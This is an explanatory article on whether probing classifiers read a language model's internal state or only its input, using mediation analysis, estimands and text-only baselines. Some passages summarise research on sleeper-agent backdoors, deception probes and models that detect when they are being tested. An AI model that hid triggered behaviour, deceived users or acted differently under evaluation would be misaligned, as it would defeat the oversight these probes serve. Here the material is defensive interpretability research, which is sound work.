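# Does a probe read a model's internal state or its input? Mediation analysis for probing classifiers

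## What a probe measures and what mediation analysis is

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts some property from the internal values of a neural network. To build one, researchers run the network on labeled examples (such as true or false, or honest or deceptive), record its internal values, and train the probe to predict each example's label from those values, without changing the network. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers had already trained classifiers to decode what a person was looking at from brain activity. People now build probes to check whether a language model represents a statement as true, is deceiving its user, or has the knowledge to answer a question.

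A network computes its internal values from its input, so a probe that predicts well may be detecting something the network inferred from the text or only the text's wording. Mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference, addresses this kind of problem by splitting the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not.

### Activations, layers and token positions

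Most current probing work concerns transformers, the architecture behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention module moves information between token positions, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both modules add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

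$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\text{output of attention}_k + \text{output of MLP}_k\big)$$

where $x$ is the input and $h_0(x)$ is its initial encoding, before any layer has acted on it.

"Activations" will mean the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3-8B, a small open model common in this literature, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 vectors. Anyone training a probe has to choose which of these to use. The final token is a common choice because each position in a standard language model receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the final one can draw on the whole text. The choice of layer is less settled. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which describes sabotage and deception probes, uses six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network.

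The term $h_0(x)$ stays in the sum at every depth. Later layers can cancel it, but nothing forces them to.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s(x) = w^\top h_\ell(x) + b$$

The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a penalty on the labelled examples. The linear probes in *Telling FIBS* use the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)})$, where the label $y$ is +1 for falsehoods and −1 otherwise. They also divide the activations by a fixed scale. The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) needs less computation because it skips the search and sets $w$ to the average activation over deceptive examples minus the average over truthful ones.

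Suppose a toy network has two activations and the fitted probe has $w = (1.5, -0.5)$ and $b = 0.1$, with true statements as the positive class. A true statement with activations $(1.2, -0.4)$ scores $1.8 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.1$, which gives a loss of about 0.12. A false statement with a score of 0.4 is misclassified because its score is above zero, and its loss is about 0.91. During training, the second statement would therefore change the weights much more than the first.

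The probe then scores six statements that were not used to fit it. The three true statements score 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and the three false ones score 0.4, −1.2 and −1.9. Accuracy is the share of examples on the correct side of the threshold, here four out of six, or 67%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

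Some concepts are quantities, such as the probability that a model will answer a question correctly. The usual score for these is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

All of these scores need to be computed on examples that were not used to fit the probe or choose its layer. A researcher who tries every layer on the test set and reports the best score will overstate the result. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene or abstain, avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

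### Three sources of a high score

For a fixed network, the activations $H$ are a function of the input $X$, so $H$ cannot contain any information about the label that $X$ lacks. A powerful enough predictor could therefore get from the raw text whatever the probe gets from the activations. According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists call the mistake of ignoring this "decoding from the retina". In principle, one can decode from the retina which object a person sees, even though the retina does not recognise objects.

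So a good score is compatible with three quite different stories.

One possible explanation for a probe's accuracy is that surface features of the text have carried forward into the activations. If the false statements in a dataset contain "not" more often than the true ones, a probe can score well by detecting "not", which the network encoded at the start and never removed.

A probe can also succeed because the network computed something that the input doesn't state. Nothing in the wording of "Lima is the capital of Peru" marks it as true, so a network that separates such sentences from false ones of the same form is using knowledge from its training.

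The remaining explanation is that the probe may have learned a rule from its labels that the network doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that an overly expressive probe can memorise random labels. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about probes for safety-relevant properties. Keeping the probe linear reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit any labelling of 4,097 training examples unless the points are arranged in a special way. Testing on new examples exposes pure memorisation, but not a rule that happens to hold across the whole dataset, including the test portion.

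Recent results suggest that how well text features can match a probe depends heavily on the concept being probed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports a published critique by Wang and colleagues, according to which probes for malicious inputs learn superficial patterns and simple counts of short word sequences do about as well. The same paper then used such text features to predict whether a safety classifier's verdict agrees with the deployer's policy. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the text features caught between 7% and 56% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while probes on its internal state caught between 29% and 81%. The probes led by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination.

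*Why2Speak* found both patterns in a single setting. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, probes did only modestly better than a classifier fitted to the prompt text, but afterward they did substantially better. The paper concludes that the extra information appeared during reasoning. This is plausible, but the later activations also depend on the reasoning text, which the classifier was not given. Some of the gain could therefore come from information stated in that text.

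### Truth, deception and knowledge

For some uses, the source of the score hardly matters. Barez and colleagues describe probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A simple linear probe identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. That makes it an excellent alarm, and Barez and colleagues defend it as one, but they list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results among the inappropriate uses of probes.

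A probe's accuracy alone does not establish what the model represents. In a 2024 experiment described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on activations for true and false statements. Using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and after some intermediate processing, the classifier labelled new statements with 94% accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* infers that the model is already determining truth in its early to middle layers. But true statements may pair words that often occur together in ordinary text, and the probe could be detecting that instead.

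A peak in probe accuracy in the middle of a network is also weak evidence that the model works out its answer there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites peaks around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B for probes on models instructed to answer truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. Before the first layer, the activations at the final position encode only the final token, and attention has to bring in information from the earlier words. A probe for a surface feature of the whole text would therefore also improve with depth, at least at first.

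Deception adds a problem with the labels. If a researcher fits a truth probe on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the labels fit "truth" and "prescribed answer" equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers deceptive contexts with two possible answers, where the prescribed answer is the false one and the two sets of labels are therefore exact opposites. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.9 then has an AUROC of 0.1 as a truth detector, because the two figures always sum to one, whatever the model is doing. The paper found that a linear probe could still recover the truth from the activations while the model was deceiving, so the 0.1 alone would not show that the model had lost track of the truth.

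A probe that predicts whether a small model can answer a question may be relying on features of the question itself, such as its length, the year it mentions or its number of capitalised words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a constant guess of the most common label and a classifier fitted to the prompt.

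### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

Causal inference uses diagrams to show what causes a result, such as a probe's score. A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The simplest diagram of probing is the chain $X \rightarrow H \rightarrow \hat{Y}$, in which the input $X$ determines the activations $H$, and the activations determine the probe's output $\hat{Y}$.

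In the standard mediation diagram, a treatment $A$ affects an outcome $Y$ both directly and through a mediator $M$. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, illustrates this with an educational programme ($A$) that changes how much homework students do ($M$) and their exam scores ($Y$). The programme might raise scores through better teaching or by getting students to study more at home.

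The computer scientist Judea Pearl also devised the do-operator, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. $E[Y \mid A=1]$ is the average score among students who happen to be in the programme. $E[Y \mid do(A=1)]$ is the average score if someone put every student in it. The two can differ a great deal if the programme is optional and motivated students sign up for it, because the first average then partly reflects their motivation.

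Potential outcomes express the same idea for each individual. $Y(a)$ is the score a student would get if the treatment were set to $a$, and $M(a)$ is the homework the student would then do. $Y(a,m)$ is the score if the treatment were set to $a$ and the homework to $m$.

### The four effects

The total effect is the average change in the outcome when the treatment goes from 0 to 1 and the mediator responds as it normally would:

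$$TE = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

The controlled direct effect fixes the mediator at one level $m$ for everybody:

$$CDE(m) = E[Y(1,m) - Y(0,m)]$$

The natural direct effect leaves each individual's mediator at the value it would have had without treatment:

$$NDE = E[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))]$$

And the natural indirect effect withholds the treatment but moves the mediator to the value it would have had with treatment:

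$$NIE = E[Y(0,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))]$$

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001, reposted 2013) illustrates the difference between "controlled" and "natural" direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug causes headaches, so a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is measured with aspirin held at its untreated level, which is zero, so the drug does nothing and the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is measured with aspirin fixed at a chosen dose, and at a normal dose the drug works, so the effect is positive.

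There is no controlled indirect effect, because the direct path has no variable that can be held fixed to block it, whereas holding the mediator fixed blocks the indirect path. The definition of the indirect effect above is Pearl's. Some authors instead define it as $TE - NDE$, so that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total effect. Pearl objects that this quantity describes a change in a different direction from the other effects.

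A linear model shows the arithmetic. Let

$$M = 0.5A, \qquad Y = 2A + 3M$$

In the school example, the programme adds half an hour of homework a day, each hour of homework adds three points to the exam score, and the programme adds two points by itself. Without the programme, $M = 0$ and $Y = 0$. With it, $M = 0.5$ and $Y = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5$, so the total effect is 3.5. If homework is held at any level $m$, the programme raises the score by $(2 + 3m) - 3m = 2$, which is the controlled direct effect at every $m$ and also the natural direct effect. Giving students the extra half hour of homework without the programme raises the score by $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, which is the natural indirect effect. The natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

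$A$ and $M$ interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The controlled direct effect then varies with $m$, and the natural direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total effect. In the aspirin example, if aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, both natural effects are zero even though the drug cures the patient.

### Where the definitions come from

Linear versions of this analysis go back to Sewall Wright's path analysis in the 1920s. Robins and Greenland (1992) studied the general case in epidemiology in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. They found that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give biased answers. Even a trial that randomises the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, because nobody can observe $Y(1,M(0))$,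 the outcome for a student who is in the programme but does the homework they would have done outside it. By Pearl's account, researchers then did not pursue natural effects for nine years, until the 2001 paper gave general definitions and the conditions under which data can determine these effects. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with popularising the approach for neural networks, where the mediators are the network's own components.

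## Deciding which effect to measure

It is not useful to measure what share of the input's effect on a probe passes through the activations, because the answer is always 100%. The obvious way to apply mediation analysis would measure this share, since it uses the chain $X \rightarrow H \rightarrow \hat{Y}$, with the input as the treatment, the activations as the mediator and the probe's output as the outcome.

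The probe receives only the activations, so its output is $\hat{Y} = g(H)$. If the input changes from $x$ to $x'$ while the activations are held at $H(x)$, the output stays at $g(H(x))$, so the natural direct effect is zero. The natural indirect effect, $g(H(x')) - g(H(x))$, therefore equals the total effect. This is true regardless of what the network has learned, even if its weights are random and the probe counts commas.

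*Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) calls the absence of a direct effect "full mediation" and treats it as a hypothesis to test against data. Finding that a drug works only by lowering blood pressure would be a discovery, but a probe has full mediation by design because the researcher gives it only the activations at one layer and one token position. Those activations carry the input's entire effect on the probe, but not necessarily its entire effect on the model's answer, since the model can also draw on other positions.

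A better question has to change part of the chain. It can split the input into the concept and the surface features, use a mediator smaller than a whole layer, or replace the probe's output with a different outcome. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend deciding what to measure before choosing a method. They call this target the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. An estimator is a procedure for approximating that quantity from data. Two studies can both report how much a probe "depends on the model's representation" but have different estimands, so their numbers may differ even if both are right.

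### Five questions and their estimands

In the table, $C$ is the concept's value for an input and also serves as the label, and $F$ is a surface feature of the input, such as its format. Both are 0 or 1 for simplicity. $O$ is the model's own output, $Z$ is a chosen set of components such as attention heads, $w$ is the probe's weight vector, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. "Score" is how well the best predictor using the listed inputs scores on new data, and "Acc" is the accuracy of a probe fitted to a given model.

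| Question | Treatment | Mediator or fixed variable | Outcome | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditional gain: what do the activations add to the surface features in predicting the label? | Giving the predictor $H$ | $F$, which both predictors have | Score at predicting $C$ | $\text{Score}(F,H) - \text{Score}(F)$ |
| 2. Concept effect: what does the concept do to the probe's output when the surface stays the same? | $C$ | $F$, fixed at $f$ | $\hat{Y}$ | $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(C{=}1, F{=}f)] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(C{=}0, F{=}f)]$ |
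| The reverse, the surface effect | $F$ | $C$, fixed at $c$ | $\hat{Y}$ | $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(C{=}c, F{=}1)] - E[\hat{Y} \mid do(C{=}c, F{=}0)]$ |
| 3. Component effect: how much of an input's effect on the probe passes through chosen components? | Input, from $x$ to $x'$ | $Z$, the mediator | $\hat{Y}$ | $E[\hat{Y}(x, Z(x')) - \hat{Y}(x, Z(x))]$ |
| 4. Output effect: what does the probed direction do to the model's output? | $w^\top H$, from $a$ to $a'$ | The input and the rest of $H$ | $O$ | $E[O \mid do(w^\top H{=}a')] - E[O \mid do(w^\top H{=}a)]$ |
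| 5. Training effect: how much of the probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned? | $\theta$, from control to trained | The data and the way of fitting the probe | Accuracy of the refitted probe | $\text{Acc}(\theta_{\text{trained}}) - \text{Acc}(\theta_{\text{control}})$ |

The conditional gain compares two predictors and requires no intervention. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, which is how much information a neural response adds about one feature when the others are already known. Their example is a search for a neural response to the ripeness of apples. If the red apples in the experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones don't, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding colour to the analysis exposes the mistake, because a response to colour carries no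 information about ripeness among apples of the same colour. But this works only if the experimenter thinks to include colour. The conditional gain has the same weakness, since it counts any surface feature that the researcher left off the list as a contribution of the activations.

Measuring the concept effect requires changing the inputs. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) defined a version of it for image classifiers, in which the concept changes and everything else in the image stays the same. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar left the prediction unchanged, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that rates a concept's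 importance from correlations, still gave colour a score of 1.0.

The definition assumes that the concept can be changed without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude one another. A prompt cannot become a Python program while its surface remains plain English prose, so the concept effect is undefined for that pair. When the concept and the surface can vary separately, researchers can write prompts for every combination.

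The component effect is a natural indirect effect with a smaller mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used such effects to study gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that", and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of that change passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". In a related experiment, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

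Vig and colleagues measured effects on the model's output. To explain a probe, one would instead measure the effect on the probe's score, using components before the layer the probe reads. The input must also be able to affect the score without passing through those components. If $Z$ contains the residual stream at every position of an earlier layer, everything later depends on the input only through $Z$, so the mediated share is again 100%.

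Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, also measured the effect on the probe's output. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and removed or injected the features with the largest weights in a probe for relations such as "antonym". This reliably shifted the probe's output on Llama 3.1 8B, but the shifts were weak or unstable on two smaller models. Because they edited the representation the probe reads, their results show which features the probe relies on, but not how the network produced them. Diera and Scherp make no claim about the model's own predictions.

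Supporting a claim of that sort requires measuring the output effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* estimated it for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B by removing groups of sparse features and checking whether the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Some features weighed heavily in the probe but ranked low on a measure of the answer's sensitivity to them. Removing these features changed the probe's readout but flipped the answer on only 6% of statements. Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the answer flipped it on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. So a probe can be accurate even when much of what it reads has little effect on the model's answer.

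To measure the training effect, the researcher holds the data and the fitting procedure fixed and changes the model, for instance to one with random weights. Vig and colleagues made this comparison for gender bias. Swapping a profession for a gendered word multiplied the ratio by about 113 on average in the small GPT-2, and by 1.12 in the same architecture with random weights. The bias therefore came from training. Probe accuracy is harder to attribute to training, because an untrained network's activations still contain information about the text that a probe can use.

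### Two probes that look alike

A made-up dataset shows how far these quantities can diverge. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a prompt comes from a test of the model ($C = 1$) or from ordinary use ($C = 0$). The surface feature $F$ is 1 if the prompt has the layout of a benchmark question. Among 1,000 prompts, half are tests, and the layout agrees with the concept 95% of the time:

| | Benchmark layout ($F=1$) | Ordinary layout ($F=0$) |
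|---|---|---|
| Test ($C=1$) | 475 | 25 |
| Ordinary use ($C=0$) | 25 | 475 |

Probe A outputs $F$ and probe B outputs $C$. The activations store $F$ and $C$ along separate directions, so editing one doesn't change the other. The model's yes-or-no answer depends only on $F$, which it reads from the same direction as probe A.

| | Probe A (reads the layout) | Probe B (reads the concept) |
|---|---|---|
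| Accuracy | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Gain over the layout alone | 0 | 0.05 |
| Effect of $C$ with $F$ fixed | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of $F$ with $C$ fixed | 1 | 0 |
| Share of the model's answers that change when someone flips the probed direction | 1 | 0 |

To measure a single probe's gain, the researcher adds the probe's output to $F$ instead of all the activations. Probe A only repeats the layout, so it adds nothing. Probe B corrects the predictions on the 50 prompts where the layout is misleading, 5% of the total.

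Changing the concept always changes B's output and never changes A's, but B is only slightly more accurate. A reader who saw only the accuracies might attribute the gain to a better choice of layer. The gain is small because the layout already predicts 95% of the labels correctly, which leaves B at most 0.05 to add. With the same probe, the gain would be 0.50 if the layout agreed with the concept half the time and 0.01 if it agreed 99% of the time, but the concept effect would be 1 in every case. At 100% agreement, the researcher could not distinguish A from B with the dataset and would have to write new prompts.

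The gain in accuracy can even be zero. Suppose a version of B misreads the concept at random on 5% of prompts. When its output agrees with the layout, the best prediction is the one they share. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the best prediction from both together is still correct 95% of the time. Accuracy therefore doesn't improve, although changing the concept with the layout fixed still moves the probe's average output by 0.90. A score that takes confidence into account, such as the logistic loss, would improve by about 0.17 bits per prompt, because agreement between the two justifies more confidence than either alone.

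A probe's output can also depend on both the concept and the layout. For example, a probe that fires only on test prompts with a benchmark layout is right on 975 of the 1,000 prompts. Its concept effect is 1 among prompts with that layout and 0 among the rest, which is why the formula fixes $F$ at a stated value. Reporting only the average over the two layouts would hide the fact that the probe never detects tests that look like ordinary conversation.

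The last row of the table shows how flipping each probe's direction affects the model's answers. The model's answer depends only on the layout, so flipping A's direction changes every answer and flipping B's changes none. B is still the one to use for detecting tests, because A doesn't detect them. Changing the model's answers by editing its activations requires A, though A probably shouldn't be called a probe for tests.

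Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found close counterparts of both probes in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovers much of the published scores of evaluation probes, much as probe A does in the toy case.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

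The five estimands require different kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues classify questions about a model's internals using the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung, association, covers whether $A$ and $B$ vary together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing $A$ changes $B$. The highest, the counterfactual, covers whether changing $A$ would have changed $B$ in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

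Their running example is refusal. Suppose a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused them and finds that the activations at some layer predict the label. This is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode some other property that affects both the activations and the refusal. If the researcher then replaces the activations and the refusal rate changes, that is interventional evidence, limited to the prompts and replacements they tried. A counterfactual claim would be about what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

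Probing and the conditional gain measure only association, so no gain, however large, can establish that the model uses the information. Many different directions can also give equally accurate probes, so accuracy doesn't identify which direction to investigate. We measure the concept effect by intervening on the input, the output effect by intervening on the activations, and the training effect by intervening on the parameters.

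The component effect is harder to classify. It is defined by running the network on one input while some components take the values they would have had on another. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026), a statistical paper on mediation, describes this combination as requiring two incompatible interventions, so nobody can observe it in people. Vig and colleagues note that it can be produced in a network. One can run the network on "man", save a neuron's value, and insert that value into a run on "nurse".

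By that argument, the component effect is a counterfactual that anyone can compute. However, Joshi and colleagues place activation patching, the technique used to compute it, on the intervention rung of the causal ladder. In their view, a true counterfactual also needs a structural model that specifies which background factors stay fixed in the particular case, and they say it is an open question when interventions and counterfactuals coincide in transformers. The disagreement seems to be mostly about which variables a claim involves. With the input and any random sampling fixed, the network's own equations are a complete structural model of its activations, so a claim about a neuron on a given prompt needs nothing more. But those equations don't include a variable called "honesty" or "refusal", so extending the claim from the neuron to one of those concepts takes further assumptions.

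Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports under this classification. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims it could score, 53.5% could be read as at least one rung above the evidence. About 12% were two rungs above, and the typical case was a probing result reported as "the model encodes X".

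The figure depends a lot on the coding rules. They counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers use the word to mean only "is decodable from". Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. The figure is therefore better evidence that the vocabulary is ambiguous than that the findings are false. Papers could remove most of the ambiguity by stating their estimand, whatever verb they use.

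### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this argument about brains before it became common for language models. Jones and Kording (2019) stated their position in the title of a short paper, *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*. When neuroscientists say that neurons "represent" or "encode" a stimulus, they usually mean that the neurons help turn the stimulus into behaviour. That would make the neurons mediators, and Jones and Kording doubted that the usual recordings could show this.

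Let $s$ be a stimulus, $r$ the recorded activity and $b$ the behaviour. If the recording captured every relevant neuron, the causal effect of $r$ on $b$ would be

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,b)}{\text{Cov}(s,r)}$$

Real recordings capture only a tiny share of the neurons, so the formula can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a stimulus raises the activity of the recorded neurons and some unrecorded neurons by one unit each. Only the unrecorded neurons affect behaviour, which increases by two units for each unit of their activity. The formula then gives the recorded neurons an effect of 2, although their true effect is zero.

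Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that would together make a claim of mediation more believable: the neurons correlate with the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing them abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and the same activity is absent from parallel pathways. They say experiments that provide all four are rare and generally not feasible in mammals.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, drew a similar conclusion about decoding from brain activity. Successful decoding shows that a region contains some information in a format the decoder can use, but it only weakly constrains theories of what the region computes. They also warn that the region may not lie on every causal path from input to behaviour. Pohl and colleagues are less pessimistic. They treat decoding as evidence for one of several aspects of representation.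 Another aspect, in their view, is whether the brain uses the response downstream, which needs its own evidence.

The practical obstacle largely disappears for a language model with open weights. A researcher can record every activation, rerun the same input repeatedly and change any component, so the experiments that Jones and Kording thought infeasible can be done in an afternoon. But a probe at one layer and one token position still reads only part of the model's state. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network with two internal states that solves puzzles, including mazes. Both states contained information about the whole path through a maze, but copying one of them from one run into another transferred the path much more strongly than copying the other. Removing the directions that the probes had found changed the network's behaviour about as little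 as removing random directions.

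## Predicting the label from the input alone

A probe's score means little until we know how well a classifier could do without the activations. The usual way to find out is to build a text-only baseline, a second classifier that predicts the same label from the input without the probed model's activations. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy alone is no evidence that the model computed the label. If the probe does better, how much that shows depends on how good the baseline was.

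### Setting up the comparison

The researcher should list the surface features before looking at any probe scores, because it is tempting to stop adding features once the probe beats the input-only baseline. Checking for shortcuts early can also expose a flawed target before the researcher runs the experiment. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) wanted to know whether a model that chooses between two paths through a small graph also represents the path it doesn't take. Sion planned to have a probe predict where the untaken path ended, but checked 300 pilot examples before recording any activations and found that this endpoint always had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A classifier could have found it by comparing numbers, so Sion chose a different target.

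Both classifiers need the same training and test examples. If the dataset contains several versions of one problem, they should all be in the training set or all in the test set, since otherwise either classifier can score well by recognising the problem.

The baseline's performance also depends on how many labels it is trained on. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) fitted a toxicity classifier to TF-IDF features, which count the words in each text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. Its AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples and 0.836 with 500. Training the baseline on 500 labels and the probe on 5,000 would therefore widen the gap between them by about 0.07 for a reason unrelated to the activations.

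*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, uses a method worth copying. It fits separate logistic regressions to the activations and the text, using the same eight folds (portions of the data that take turns as the test set). The text classifiers use single words, single words plus pairs of adjacent words, or sequences of three to five characters, and a further baseline uses only the prompt's length. The paper reports the best of these baselines, which used character sequences.

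It is easy to tune a probe more carefully than the text classifier it is compared with. *Regime-Conditional Verification* chose the regularisation of its probes (the penalty on large weights) from a grid of values but left its text classifier at the software's default. Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the probes' lead, which was large, but it could easily explain a lead of two or three percentage points.

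Choosing the best layer also favours the probe. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports the probe's best score across 29 layers and the baseline's best score across only four sets of prompt features, so the probe would score slightly higher on average even if the activations added nothing. The paper includes a check with shuffled labels and advises against treating margins of about one percentage point as evidence.

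A paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the difference between the two classifiers' scores. The researcher draws a new test set from the original one with replacement, scores both classifiers on it and records the difference, then repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. Scoring both classifiers on the same draw ensures that they are tested on the same mix of easy and hard examples. When examples come in groups, such as four versions of one problem, each draw should take whole groups, or the interval will usually be too narrow.

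### Choosing the baseline

| Baseline | What it can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length, format, keywords | The cues on the researcher's list | Misses every other cue |
| N-grams (short sequences of words or characters) | Vocabulary, stock phrases, punctuation | Misses most of what depends on sentence structure |
| Small sentence encoder (a model that turns a text into one vector) | Topic, type of question, rough meaning | Has little factual knowledge |
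| A different language model | Nearly anything in the text, plus its own knowledge | May repeat the computation under study |
| The probed model's output probabilities | The model's confidence in its next token | Not text-only, since they come from the model's own activations |

A baseline that is too weak gives the probe credit for surface cues, but one that is too strong can match the probe by using more than surface cues. Suppose a probe on one model separates true statements about capital cities from false ones, and a classifier fitted to a different model's activations does just as well. Both models have learned that Lima is the capital of Peru. The tie is no evidence that the probe relies on wording, because the baseline also uses a model's knowledge of capitals, which is what the researcher was testing for.

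Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, show how much the choice can matter. They wrote 155 physics problems in four versions each, differing only in a detail that cannot affect the answer, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They called a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail could cut the model's probability for the correct answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Half of the 140 problems they labelled were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 135 problems in the comparison, a linear probe on layer 18 predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760.

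| Compared with | AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A language model asked to judge, with no training | 0.480 | 0.28 |
| A probe on the input embeddings, before any layer | 0.567 | 0.19 |
| A classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 | 0.16 |
| A TF-IDF classifier on the prompt | 0.651 | 0.11 |
| A comparison of the model's outputs on two versions | 0.668 | 0.09 |
| A classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 | 0.03 |

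Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so it is high when the model is unsure. The 95% interval for the probe's lead over entropy runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data don't show which is better. The probe's 0.760 is also the best result from 28 layers, and the interval doesn't account for that choice.

Mishra and colleagues recommend a fitted baseline like this as the default because practitioners can use it to judge whether a probe is worth the access it requires. That seems right for someone deciding whether to install one. But the entropy comes from the same forward pass as the activations, so a tie between the probe and the entropy baseline doesn't suggest that the probe is picking up wording. Both may be measuring the model's uncertainty. The 0.11 lead is the relevant one for judging whether the probe detects more than the prompt's words.

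The language-model judge did worst, at roughly chance. A large model is not necessarily a strong baseline, and this one had no labelled examples to learn from.

A better text representation does not always close the gap either. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, and tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, while classifiers using n-grams or a sentence encoder were right about 62% of the time. The text classifiers scored low partly because the requests were meant to fool them, so the probes' accuracy is the more useful result.

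### How much of hallucination prediction comes from the question

Hallucination prediction means predicting, before a model answers a factual question, whether the answer will be wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) divides the information a probe could use into two parts. Question-side information is the same for any model, such as the topic or whether the question allows only yes or no. Model-side information depends on the model, such as whether it has learned the fact.

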